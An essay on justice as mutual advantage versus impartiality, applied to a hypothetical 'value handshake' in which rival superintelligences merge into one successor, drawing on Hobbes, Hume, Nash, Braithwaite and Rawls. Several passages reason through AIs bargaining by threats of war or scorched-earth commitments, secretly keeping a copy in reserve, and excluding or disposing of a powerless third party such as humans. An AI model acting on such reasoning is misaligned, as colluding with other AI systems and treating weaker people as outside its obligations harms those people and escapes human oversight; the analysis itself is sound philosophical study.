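# Justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality in agreements among superintelligences

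## Two conceptions of justice and a merger of two AIs' objectives

A value handshake is a proposed deal in which rival AI systems replace themselves with a single successor that pursues a weighted mix of their objectives. The usual example comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. Humans build an AI whose only aim is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose only aim is to turn it into thumbtacks. Both are superintelligences, systems that far outstrip humans at almost any intellectual task, and when they meet they could fight over everything between them. Suppose both know and agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI a 40% chance. Alexander suggests that instead of fighting, each would rewrite its own programming to become a "child" superintelligence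 whose design they had already agreed on, and the child would make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

Whether that deal is just depends on what makes terms just, and political philosophers have given two main answers. According to justice as mutual advantage, just terms are those from which each party gains, compared with what it could get without agreement. According to justice as impartiality, just terms are those that people could reasonably accept once they set bargaining power aside. The two conceptions give different answers wherever one party is stronger than another. In Alexander's case, the 60 and the 40 are odds of winning a war, and he gives the paperclip AI no other claim to the larger share.

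### Why merge at all

Alexander gives five reasons against war. Either side might lose and be wiped out. Weapons use up material that could have become paperclips. Even the winner might be left too weak to hold off a third party. The loser might find a way to ruin what they were fighting over, perhaps through vacuum collapse, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe. Finally, both AIs could predict the result beforehand, so they would not need to fight.

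These reasons to merge do not all carry the same weight. The danger of losing everything matters only to an agent that dislikes gambles. An AI that values its billionth paperclip exactly as much as its first is indifferent between a 60% chance of the whole universe and a certain 60% of it, so its reason to merge should be to avoid the waste of a conflict. The point about prediction, read literally, fits badly with the rest of the case. If both AIs knew who would win, the odds would be 100 to 0, and a merger that followed the odds would give the loser nothing. The argument works only if the AIs can agree on the odds but cannot foresee the result. The possibility of a scorched-earth defence endangers both sides, but it also strengthens the weaker side's bargaining position. If that side can wreck what the winner would inherit, it might expect better terms than its 40% chance suggests.

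The two AIs could instead sign an ordinary peace treaty and take half the universe each. Alexander prefers the merger for two reasons. Some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a single owner can put each to its best use without trading. A single owner can also present a united front if a third party appears. Both are real gains, though trade between neighbours would capture some of the first. But he compares a 60-40 merger with a 50-50 treaty, so the shares differ as well as the efficiency. The paperclip AI gains from both differences. The thumbtack AI gives up a tenth of the universe, so it would choose the merger only if the better use of resources made up for that loss, or if it thought the paperclip AI would never have signed the treaty.

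Alexander published the essay on April Fools' Day and acknowledged that he was half joking. The handshake is part of a longer speculation that ends with a single entity that spans all possible universes and is identical to the moral law. Along the way, he suggests that such a pact might give weaker members more weight than their strength alone would, because each member could have been the weak one. The passage on paperclips and thumbtacks does not depend on the rest of the speculation, and it has been quoted separately. On LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, the wiki entry on values handshakes consists of a one-line definition and a long quotation from that passage.

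The core of the case against war also predates the essay and does not depend on superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon set it out for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, yet it keeps happening. If both sides lose anything by fighting, both would have done better to accept the final outcome without the fight. This holds even where one side expects to gain from war, since it would gain more by getting the same result peacefully. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the parties from striking that bargain, not just that one of them expected to gain by fighting.

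Fearon finds two good explanations for why bargaining fails and one weaker one. Leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to exaggerate both, so talks may fail to reveal which bargains both sides would accept. Or the parties can see a bargain but cannot commit to it, because one of them would later have a reason to break it. The weaker explanation is that some issues, such as which prince takes a throne, may be impossible to divide. Fearon doubts this explains much, since states can usually offer side payments, link one issue to another, or take turns.

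Alexander assumes that the AIs agree on the odds, that they trust each other, and that matter divides very finely into paperclips and thumbtacks, which removes all three obstacles. But the merger itself also helps with commitment. A treaty leaves two parties in place, and the one that grows stronger may break it. Fearon traces preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can, to this problem. After a complete merger, no separate party remains to break the deal. The difficulty instead arises at signing, when each AI must be sure that the other is really rewriting itself and not keeping a copy in reserve.

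The argument shows that, under very broad conditions, Fearon's rational parties will have some settlement that both prefer to war. Usually they will have many, and the argument does not determine which to choose.

### Two tests for the same deal

The labels for the two conceptions come from the political philosopher Brian Barry. *Theories of Justice* (Barry, 1989) contrasts the idea that justice arises from a sense that everyone benefits from limits on self-interest with the idea that justice is a matter of impartiality.

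The first idea, justice as mutual advantage, belongs to the tradition of Thomas Hobbes. Cross's *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (2001), a review of the debate over Barry's later work, describes it as equating justice with a social agreement that makes every participant better off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, theorists in this tradition, called contractarians, assume that people mainly pursue their own interests and accept rules because others can hurt them and because they gain from cooperating. A contractarian would ask whether each AI can expect more from the successor under the 60-40 deal than it would get if talks broke down. The weaker AI could object by showing that it does no better with the deal than without it, but not merely by pointing out that the stronger one has more.

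That still leaves open what "without it" means. An AI will find almost any offer attractive if it compares the deal with being conquered, but not if it compares the deal with being left in peace. Not all contractarians accept a threat of conquest as a legitimate starting point. David Gauthier, the most influential of them in recent decades, held that nobody may enter the bargain with gains made by worsening someone else's position.

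For impartiality, Barry borrowed a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. As Cross reports it, people look for rules that no one could reasonably reject. They know who they are, what they own and what they want from life, but each also wants to find principles that others with the same aim could accept. *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), a review of Barry's 1995 book in Times Higher Education, quotes his description of the aim as "informed, unforced general agreement". The word "unforced" matters for the merger, since the thumbtack AI might sign at 40% simply because it would probably lose a war. Its signature would then be evidence of what it fears, but not that the terms pass Scanlon's test. An impartialist would ask what reason the paperclip AI could offer for the larger share without mentioning the war. The impartialist would also ask this on behalf of anyone else who has to live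 with the result, even if they took no part in the talks.

This test is complicated to apply to machines because Barry's theory, on Cross's account, rests on the fundamental moral equality of human beings, and a paperclip maximiser is not human. We can say that it could reasonably reject a share of 40% or 60% only if we also assume that its aims give it claims on others. Someone who doesn't accept that assumption can still use the test, but only on behalf of beings that do have claims. Mutual advantage avoids this problem because it requires only that the parties have preferences and something to bargain with.

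Barry later recognised a third conception, justice as reciprocity, which lies between mutual advantage and impartiality. The title of Wolff's (1996) *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable* comes from Barry's three models: mutual advantage is the rational one, reciprocity the fair one, and impartiality the reasonable one. Under justice as reciprocity, people owe fair treatment to those who treat them fairly, for its own sake and not only for gain. Two AIs that held this view would keep treating each other fairly even when they could cheat safely.

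### An example with three parties

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose two AI systems, A and B, can produce 100 units of useful resources by working together. Left alone, each would hold 45. The 10-unit difference represents the gains Alexander expects from putting every resource to its best use. If A and B fight, the war destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. A wins with probability 0.6.

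To say what a war is worth to each of them one needs a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Where the outcome is uncertain, one multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results. In this example each AI's utility is simply the number of units that go to its own aim, so neither of them minds risk as such. War is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B. (A 60-40 split of the units is not the same instruction as a 60-40 weighting of two utility functions, and the two can produce very different successors.)

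| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each left alone | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| War, on average | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Agreement | open | open | 100 |

The disagreement point, or baseline, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "no agreement position" and notes that theorists picture it as more or less hostile, depending on how they think life would go without rules. The table includes a peaceful baseline, which gives each party 45, and a hostile one, which gives them 48 and 32.

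The cooperative surplus is what agreement yields beyond the disagreement point, so its size also depends on the baseline. It is 10 units if the baseline is peaceful separation and 20 if the baseline is war. Of those 20, 10 come from working together and 10 from avoiding what the AIs would lose by fighting instead of living apart. These two parts match the contractarian's two motives, the benefits of cooperation and the fear of other people.

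An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Leaving each AI alone fails this standard, since an agreement to produce 100 and share it equally would give both of them 5 more. But every division of the full 100 between A and B passes, including one in which A takes everything, so the standard rules out waste but doesn't determine the shares. Because war is an alternative to agreement, B will not accept less than 32 and A will not accept less than 48. Any division in which A receives between 48 and 68 therefore leaves both at least as well off as fighting. The width of that range, 20 units, equals the amount the war would destroy, which illustrates Fearon's point.

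A's threat of war is credible, meaning that A would have reason to carry it out if talks failed, because A expects 48 units from war and only 45 from peaceful separation. B expects 32 from war and 45 from peace, so it would never start a war. If A attacked, it would gain only 3 units on average, and B would lose 13. If A's chance of winning fell below 56.25%, or if the war destroyed more than 25 units, A would prefer peaceful separation and B could treat the threat as a bluff. A theory that lets threats set the baseline therefore makes B's fair share depend on rather small facts about weapons.

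A and B are equal in everything except fighting, and each holds 45 when left alone. Alexander says that the successor would share its parents' values in proportion to their strength, "or chance of military victory, or whatever", as if these measures would roughly agree. Here the proportion is 50-50 if measured by what each can hold on its own, but 60-40 if measured by the odds of victory.

The example can also include a third party, H, such as a small human community, a herd of animals or a much weaker AI. H could live well on 2 units. It cannot add to the 100 units that A and B produce, and it cannot reduce that total by sabotage or by withholding anything they need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarian theories generally require that a party to the contract be able to contribute to the social product or at least threaten its stability, because everyone included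 has to gain from the inclusion of everyone else. H can do neither. The entry lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those whom this requirement may leave outside the realm of justice.

Providing for H would take only one unit from each of A and B, a fifth of the surplus even on the peaceful baseline. But efficiency doesn't require them to do so. A division of 50 for A, 50 for B and nothing for H is Pareto optimal, because moving to 49, 49 and 2 would make A and B each slightly worse off, though that second division is Pareto optimal too. If A and B care only about their own units, neither gains anything from H's consent or loses anything from its refusal.

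## Hobbes and Hume on justice among rough equals, 1651 to 1751

The idea that people accept justice because they are too weak to do without it is much older than Hobbes. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents it as a common opinion for Socrates to answer. He says that doing wrong benefits the wrongdoer, but suffering wrong does more harm than doing it does good. People who have experienced both, and cannot get the benefit without the harm, agree to have neither, and they call whatever their laws then command just. On this account, justice is a compromise between the best position, doing wrong without being punished, and the worst, suffering wrong with no means of revenge.

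Glaucon argues that only people who cannot reach the best position have a reason to compromise, and that a truly strong man would never sign such a compact. In the example of A, B and H, the two AIs have something to fear from each other but nothing to fear from H. On Glaucon's account, they therefore have a reason to make a compact with each other but no reason to include H.

### From equality to war

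Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), denied that anyone is as strong as Glaucon's strong man. His argument begins in the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*. He grants that some people are stronger or cleverer than others but holds that even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He also argues that people are equal in mind, partly because nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and contentment is usually a sign of equal shares. This last point is closer to a joke than an argument, but little depends on it, because the rest of the derivation relies mainly on everyone being easy to kill.

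Hobbes argues that people of roughly equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Each knows that others may come to take what he has, so his most reasonable protection is to strike first and master as many people as he can, until nobody left can endanger him. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence". Even people who would be happy with modest holdings have to expand, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and nobody can survive for long by defence alone. People also fight for gain and for reputation.

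Hobbes uses "war" to mean the known readiness to fight as well as the fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. While it lasts, nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the results. Hobbes concedes that such a war probably never covered the whole world, but he points to people who lock their doors and chests even under a government, to kings who keep garrisons and spies on their borders, and to native peoples in America, many of whom he believed to live in this condition. He holds that nothing anyone does in this condition is unjust, because without a common power there is no law and no property.

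### Terms of peace and an enforcer

Hobbes argues that fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life incline people to peace, and that reason suggests terms on which they might agree, which he calls laws of nature. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he defines a law of nature as a general rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a person to do what would destroy his own life. He derives from this the rule that everyone should seek peace as far as he can hope to get it, and may otherwise use every advantage of war. It follows that each person should give up his right to all things and keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. He should do this only if others will too, because anyone who disarmed alone would make himself prey.

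A further law, in *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, requires people to keep their covenants, agreements in which one party trusts another to perform later. Hobbes defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, and whatever is not unjust is just. But whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. Justice therefore requires a power that can make the punishment for breaking a covenant greater than the benefit. Hobbes writes in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth* that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". To create that power, everyone agrees with everyone else to hand over their strength to one man or one assembly, which reduces their many wills to one.

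A value handshake looks rather like this, since it also turns several wills into one. But Hobbes's subjects go on living under their sovereign and keep the right to defend their lives. He holds that a promise not to resist force is always void, because nobody could gain anything by making it. A paperclip maximiser could gain by it, because it can cease to exist and still get what it wanted if its successor makes enough paperclips. Hobbes's limit on what people can sign away depends on their wanting above all to stay alive, and Alexander's AIs need not want that.

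The two cases also differ in what the parties know. Hobbes thinks that in the natural condition only battle reveals who is stronger, and that plainly visible odds encourage the stronger side to attack. Alexander's AIs can settle because they agree on the odds beforehand. Both can be right, because known odds make it easier to find terms that each side prefers to war. But they also let the stronger side see when it would gain by attacking, and without an enforcer nothing stops it from breaking the terms.

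Hobbes does ask for equal terms, since his ninth law of nature tells everyone to acknowledge others as equals. They should do so even if people are not in fact equal, because people who think themselves equal will refuse to make peace on any other terms. This gives no one a reason to offer equal terms to a party that will settle for less. Two AIs that both put the odds of winning a conflict at 60-40 would not think themselves equal in strength, so Hobbes's argument gives the weaker one no ground for insisting on half.

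### The Foole

Hobbes then considers an objector whom he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called "injustice". He asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable when it benefits the breaker, above all when the benefit is so great, as in seizing a kingdom, that the breaker no longer has to fear anyone's power.

Hobbes limits his reply to cases in which the other party has already performed or some power can enforce the covenant. He argues that a lucky outcome does not make an act reasonable if the agent could foresee that the act tended towards his own destruction. He also argues that nobody can survive a general war by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his helpers can join or stay in a society only if its members make a mistake, and he can't sensibly rely on that.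 A rebel who seeks the kingdom has no good reason to expect success, and if he does succeed he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

Hobbes's reply to the Foole is a good answer to an open cheat who needs allies. It is much weaker against a secret cheat, who has not declared that he breaks his covenants. It does not work against an agent who needs no allies, which was the Foole's hardest case. Hobbes can only reply that no one could reasonably expect to become that strong, so his answer depends on rough equality as much as his argument about the state of war did. Gauthier later proposed a different answer, that it is rational to become the kind of agent who keeps fair agreements even when breaking them would benefit him.

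### Covenants made from fear

A power-weighted merger is a covenant that at least one side signs because it fears a war. Hobbes argues that such fear does not invalidate a covenant. In the natural condition, a person who promises an enemy a ransom in return for his life must pay it, because he has already received the benefit. A weaker prince must also keep a disadvantageous peace that he made with a stronger one out of fear. Hobbes's general principle is that a person may lawfully promise out of fear anything he may lawfully do without being obliged to.

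In his discussion of conquest in *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes gives a further reason for holding that covenants made from fear are binding. People who choose a sovereign do so because they fear one another, while people who submit to a conqueror fear the conqueror himself. Since both submit from fear, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey if fear made a covenant void.

Most later contractarians disagree with Hobbes about agreements made under threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their usual first rule is that the parties may not use force or fraud to reach agreement. The reason is prudential, since a contract signed under threat of violence leaves the signer in the state of nature and so offers no security. Hobbes would answer that a prisoner who pays a ransom is alive, and that security comes from the sovereign, not from how the parties reached their terms.

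Hobbes also leaves little room to complain about the terms themselves. He writes that the just value of a thing is whatever the contracting parties are content to give for it. If the thumbtack AI accepts 40% to avoid a war, it suffers no injustice, and the only injustice would be to break the deal afterwards.

Hobbes qualifies this in two ways. The weaker party may go back to war if a new and just cause of fear arises, but not because of a danger it knew about when it signed. And if neither side has yet done its part and no power stands over both, any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant. A promise between two AIs to merge next year would therefore bind neither for long. But if one had already rewritten itself relying on the promise, the other would owe its part.

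### Irresistible power

In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers what would happen if equality failed altogether. He argues that people set up a sovereign by agreement because none of them could win dominion over the rest by force. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. For Hobbes, dominion belongs naturally to anyone with such power, without any covenant. He bases God's right to afflict people on omnipotence, and explicitly not on God's having created them or being gracious. He cites Job, who had done nothing to deserve his afflictions and whom God answered by pointing to divine power.

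A right of this kind is only a liberty to act, so Hobbes is not praising whatever the powerful choose to do, but he does not object on behalf of the weak either. If A and B together were irresistible to H, they could dispose of H as they liked without injustice. Hobbes says that people cannot covenant with animals because animals do not understand speech. H, as a human community, could make promises and draft a treaty, but this would not help because it would still have nothing to offer in exchange.

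Hobbes's account of equality also suggests how a merger between two strong parties could make weak parties worse off. In his account, the weakest can threaten the strongest partly because they can find confederates. While the two strong parties are rivals, a third party with a little strength might be worth having as an ally. Once they have merged, the third party has no one left to join.

### Hume's circumstances of justice

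David Hume reached a similar boundary a century later without relying on a covenant. In the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that public usefulness is the sole origin of justice, by which he mainly means the rules of property and promising. He imagines changing the conditions of human life one at a time and asks whether those rules would still serve a purpose.

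If nature supplied everything anyone could want, there would be no point in dividing goods into private property, and people already leave air and water undivided. Property would also be pointless if goods stayed scarce but everyone cared as much for others as for themselves, as people nearly do within a close family. Justice also gives way at the opposite extremes. Survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them without asking who owned it, and a virtuous man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with any sword he can find. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can increase them, and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantage of fair dealing. John Rawls later called such conditions the "circumstances of justice".

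Hume also makes rough equality of power a condition of justice, and he illustrates this with an imaginary species. These creatures live among us and are rational, but they are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not, properly speaking, be restrained by justice, and they could hold no right or property against us. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, because society "supposes a degree of equality" and our relationship with them would be one of command and obedience.

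Hume's creatures fall outside justice because they cannot hurt us in return when we take what they own. Being rational does not change this, and neither does being useful to us by obeying orders and owning things we might want. A capacity to contribute would help them only if they could also withhold the contribution.

### Humanity without justice

How much the creatures lose depends on how strong the duties of humanity are. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, points out that Hume did not regard these duties as optional. In the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, a father has a duty to care for his children, and a rich man has a moral obligation to share some of his surplus with people in need. Sugden reads these duties as no less strict than the duty to repay a debt. On his interpretation, humanity and justice differ psychologically, because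 sympathy moves us directly to help a child, whereas we approve of repaying debts only because we see the value of the general rule. He uses this reading to defend Hume against Peter Vanderschraaf, another theorist of justice as mutual advantage, who objects that Hume's version denies vulnerable people the benefits of justice.

Sugden's interpretation rests on the *Treatise*, which he prefers, though Hume asked readers to take the later *Enquiry* as the definitive statement of his views. Even if Sugden is right about the strength of the duty, the weaker creatures are in a precarious position, because in the *Enquiry* our compassion and kindness are the only check on what we do to them. That may protect them from human beings, who feel sympathy. But an AI that cares only about paperclips has no compassion, and Hume's argument gives it no other motive for restraint.

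Hume says that people already stand in this relation to animals. He is noticeably less comfortable when he turns to the Americas. The superiority of Europeans over the native peoples, he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them as toward animals, and so to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans were mistaken. Perhaps Hume meant that the native peoples had always been able to resist, in which case justice applied to them all along. But he does not say so, and Sugden observes that it is difficult to know how Hume would have supported the charge of injustice as well as inhumanity. On the theory as it stands, a larger gap in power would have made the same treatment cruel but not unjust. The stronger side also judges how large the gap is and has an interest in exaggerating it.

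Hume's next example shows that the relevant power need not be physical. He thinks that men, when united, have enough bodily force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women can commonly break up this alliance by persuasion and charm and win a share of the rights of society. He also expects the boundaries of justice to widen, from families to societies and then between societies, as people deal with each other more and see that common rules are useful. By the same reasoning, the boundaries could shrink if one side stopped needing the other.

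### How much equality the arguments need

Hume's argument requires less than rough equality. Suppose that a war between A and B still destroys 20 of the 100 units, but A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 99%. War is then worth 79.2 units to A and 0.8 to B. Settling would still save 20 units, so they still have a use for rules, though B can now be sure of getting only 0.8. Even if A were certain to win, it would get 80 units from war and could get more from an agreement. B could not win, but it could still make A feel its resentment, and for Hume that is enough for justice to apply to B.

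Hobbes's case for equal terms requires people who at least believe themselves equal, and his answer to the Foole requires that everyone need allies. An AI with a 99% chance of victory might doubt both that B is its equal and that it needs allies. It could have a good reason to sign an agreement with B but, once B had done its part, no Hobbesian reason to keep the agreement unless some greater power could force it to.

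## Bargaining theory and Rawls's objection to threat advantage, 1950 to 1971

Hobbes and Hume explained why parties of roughly equal strength would want to agree, but neither showed how to calculate the terms. A and B, for instance, could agree to give A anywhere between 48 and 68 of the 100 units. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that selects one division from such a range.

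Nash's argument for the rule does not describe offers and counter-offers. He set out conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* list four:

- **Pareto optimality.** The parties leave no possible gain unclaimed.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
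- **Scale invariance.** The result does not depend on the units in which we measure each party's utility. Doubling every number in B's utility function changes nothing about what B prefers, so it should not change what B gets.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties would choose an outcome from a wide range, they would still choose it from a narrower range that contains it.

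The rule that meets these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is war, A and B maximise (a − 48)(b − 32), where a and b are their shares and a + b = 100. Agreement saves 20 units. If A gains x of them, B gains 20 − x, and x(20 − x) is largest when x is 10. A therefore gets 58 and B gets 42.

This is close to a 60-40 split but not the same, because Nash's rule gives A what it could expect from war plus half of what the war would destroy. If war destroyed nothing, the split would be 60-40. If it destroyed 80 of the 100 units, the split would be 52-48. A gains less from its better odds when war is more destructive. The rule gives 50-50 from the peaceful baseline, where each would hold 45.

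The calculation assumes that neither AI minds risk. Suppose instead that B's utility is the square root of its units, so each extra unit matters less to it than the last and it dislikes gambles. Nash's rule would then give B only about 30.5 units. Fighting would win it 32 on average, but B would still accept the smaller, certain amount. Two AIs with the same odds of victory can therefore get different terms if one is more averse to risk.

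### Choosing a threat

In the 1950 paper, the disagreement point is fixed before bargaining starts. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) lets the parties choose it. Each first announces a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. They then apply the earlier rule, with the result of the two threats as the disagreement point. Both can foresee this second stage, so each picks its threat for the effect on the final terms.

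A and B can transfer units one for one and split the surplus equally, so the gap between their final shares equals the gap that would result if they carried out their threats. War would leave A 16 units ahead on average, while peaceful separation would leave them level. A therefore threatens war and gets 58 units to B's 42.

A threat can improve a party's terms even if that party would much rather not carry it out. If A had only a 55% chance of winning, war would be worth 44 units to it, less than peace, and B could ordinarily treat A's threat as a bluff. But in Nash's 1953 model A has bound itself to fight if they don't agree. Since war would leave A 8 units ahead of B, A gets 54 units and B gets 46. B can also gain by committing itself to a threat. Suppose A's chance is 60% again, but B commits itself to a scorched-earth defence that would leave each side with 10 units on average. B would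 lose far more in such a war than in an ordinary one, yet its threat would move the terms to 50-50.

These results depend on the parties being able to bind themselves. People find that difficult, since they can usually change their minds later. An AI that can rewrite its own programming might find it easier, if it can also prove to the other side that it has done so.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

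The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite brought bargaining theory into ethics in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in December 1954, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955). In his example, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and disturb each other when they play, so they want a fair way to divide the evenings.

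The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives utilities for the four possible outcomes on any evening. The table shows them converted to a common unit that Braithwaite proposed, so that a point for Luke counts the same as a point for Matthew.

| Evening | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 30 | 8 |
| Matthew plays alone | 15 | 36 |
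| Neither plays | 5 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 4 |

Braithwaite's solution builds on a scheme by the mathematician Howard Raiffa, which Suppes explains in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958). The scheme begins with a contest in which each man cares only about his advantage over the other. Whatever Matthew does, Luke does better in this contest by playing. Matthew also does better by playing, so both play, and Matthew finishes 4 points ahead. They then cooperate to make both as well off as possible while preserving this lead.

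The best way to do this is to take turns, with Luke playing on 17 of every 43 evenings and Matthew on the other 26. Luke then averages about 20.9 points an evening and Matthew about 24.9, so each gains the same amount compared with both playing at once. As in Nash's 1953 model, the agreement preserves the gap that would exist between the two parties without it.

Matthew gets more evenings mainly because he can put up with noise. He would rather have both of them play than have silence, whereas Luke would rather have silence, so failure to agree is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. If we change only Matthew's 4 points for both playing to 0 and keep the common unit fixed, Matthew gets 22 evenings and Luke gets 21, which cuts Matthew's advantage from nine evenings to one. Matthew does not have to be the better musician or need more practice to get the larger share.

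Nash's 1950 rule gives Luke far fewer evenings than Braithwaite's does. If the disagreement point is both men playing at once, Luke gets one evening in 14, or about 3 out of 43. Nash's rule does not compare Luke's gains with Matthew's, whereas Braithwaite's common unit allows that comparison. Gauthier later defended a rival rule that also takes account of the most each party could have hoped to gain.

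But the common unit needs its own justification. According to Suppes, Braithwaite assumed that two particular changes of strategy benefit the men equally. In each, one man switches from cautiously protecting himself to limiting the best result available to his neighbour, who remains cautious. Braithwaite defended this assumption using the geometry of a parabola. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that the two men would accept an arbitrator's advice for geometrical reasons.

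### Rawls's objection

John Rawls, who was developing his own theory of justice as fairness, objected to Braithwaite's principle as well as his geometry. In a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 1958), he wrote, "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example so that Matthew plays jazz drums and Luke plays violin sonatas, and he supposed that Matthew does not care whether Luke plays. Matthew then gets everything he wants without an agreement, so Luke has nothing to offer him. Rawls argued that, on Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever and as often as he liked.

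Rawls objected to using game theory to analyze fairness when it takes the parties' preferences and relative positions as given. He did not object to it as mathematics, or as an account of how rational, amoral egoists might behave. The drummer gets all the evenings because the noise harms Luke but does not bother the drummer, who need not intend to threaten anyone.

The best-known version of the objection comes from section 23 of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), the revised edition of his 1971 book. Rawls assumes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice" (p. 116), because a conception of justice has to rank conflicting claims in the right way. Trial by combat also ranks claims, but people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. The ranking must therefore depend on relevant facts about people and their situation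 that are independent of their social position and their power to intimidate and coerce.

Rawls states this as an assumption ("I assume"). He says that he does not derive his conditions on principles of justice from the meaning of morality, and that their merit depends on the theory they belong to. His remark therefore gives a Hobbesian contractarian little reason to change his mind. The Hobbesian could answer that 58-42 does avoid a fight, and that both sides prefer it to fighting. Rawls needs the further claim that a settlement should not reproduce the likely result of the fight it replaces, which is plausible but is the point he and the Hobbesian disagree about.

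In the attached footnote, Rawls says the missing element is a status quo that is acceptable from a moral point of view. He designed his "original position" to supply it. The parties choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their strength, talents, social position and even their aims. Rawls still has a no-agreement point, which he describes as general egoism, where everyone may pursue their own aims as they please. But nobody knows whether they would do well or badly there, so nobody can use it to demand better terms.

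Rawls can therefore allow that just terms benefit everyone, provided that the starting point is fair. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, reports that Samuel Freeman defends Rawls in this way, arguing that Rawls always meant mutual benefit relative to a fair baseline, even when he spoke of mutual advantage. On this reading, the dispute over the 58-42 split is about whether the starting point of 48 and 32 is fair.

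Rawls later applied the objection to more than violence. In a passage quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025), he treats political power, wealth and native endowments as forms of threat advantage. This puts some peaceful baselines in doubt too. Suppose that A could produce 60 units alone and B only 30, and that neither could attack the other. Nash's rule would divide the 100 units they could produce together 65-35. A's only threat is to leave, yet its larger share still comes from an advantage that Rawls wants to exclude when people choose principles for their society.

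### Bargaining and arbitration

Barry later opened *Theories of Justice* with the two musicians, in a part called "Don't Shoot the Trumpeter!". He used their case to distinguish bargaining from arbitration, then compared Braithwaite with Nash and asked what was wrong with threat advantage. According to *Brian Michael Barry*, the British Academy's memoir of him, most people thought Braithwaite's lecture had more to do with game theory than with moral philosophy. Barry instead placed it within one tradition of thinking about justice, presumably mutual advantage.

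A theory of bargaining tries to predict what the parties will settle on by themselves, given what each can do if talks fail. An arbitrator recommends what they should settle on, and it is not obvious that the recommendation should match the bargain. If Luke and Matthew ask a third person for a fair division, Luke can reasonably ask why he should lose evenings because he dislikes noise. Luke might give way because Matthew could make him miserable, but that does not show that he should have to.

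An arbitrator who ignores threats may still offer both sides something better than conflict. Suppose the arbitrator awarded A and B 50 units each. A could complain that it would have got 58 under Nash's rule, but it would still do better than the 48 it could expect from war. A would prefer war to an equal split only if its chance of victory rose above 62.5%. Up to that point, the impartial award also passes the basic test of mutual advantage.

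Nash's solution could be a prediction or a recommendation, and his conditions are compatible with either reading. Symmetry applies only when the parties' positions are already interchangeable, so although it sounds like a principle of fairness, it does not rule out an advantage for a party with better weapons. Scale invariance makes sense in a prediction, because B's behaviour does not depend on how we number its preferences. It is less attractive as a rule for an arbitrator, who may want to know whether Luke suffers more from the drums than Matthew would from silence.

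Other conditions lead to other solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that under Nash's rule, a party can end up no better off when new outcomes favourable to it become available. Rival rules avoid this but lack other properties, such as scale invariance. The entry concludes that no solution is clearly best and that choosing among them requires normative judgements. If so, a theorist cannot argue that the 58-42 split is fair because it results from a neutral calculation.

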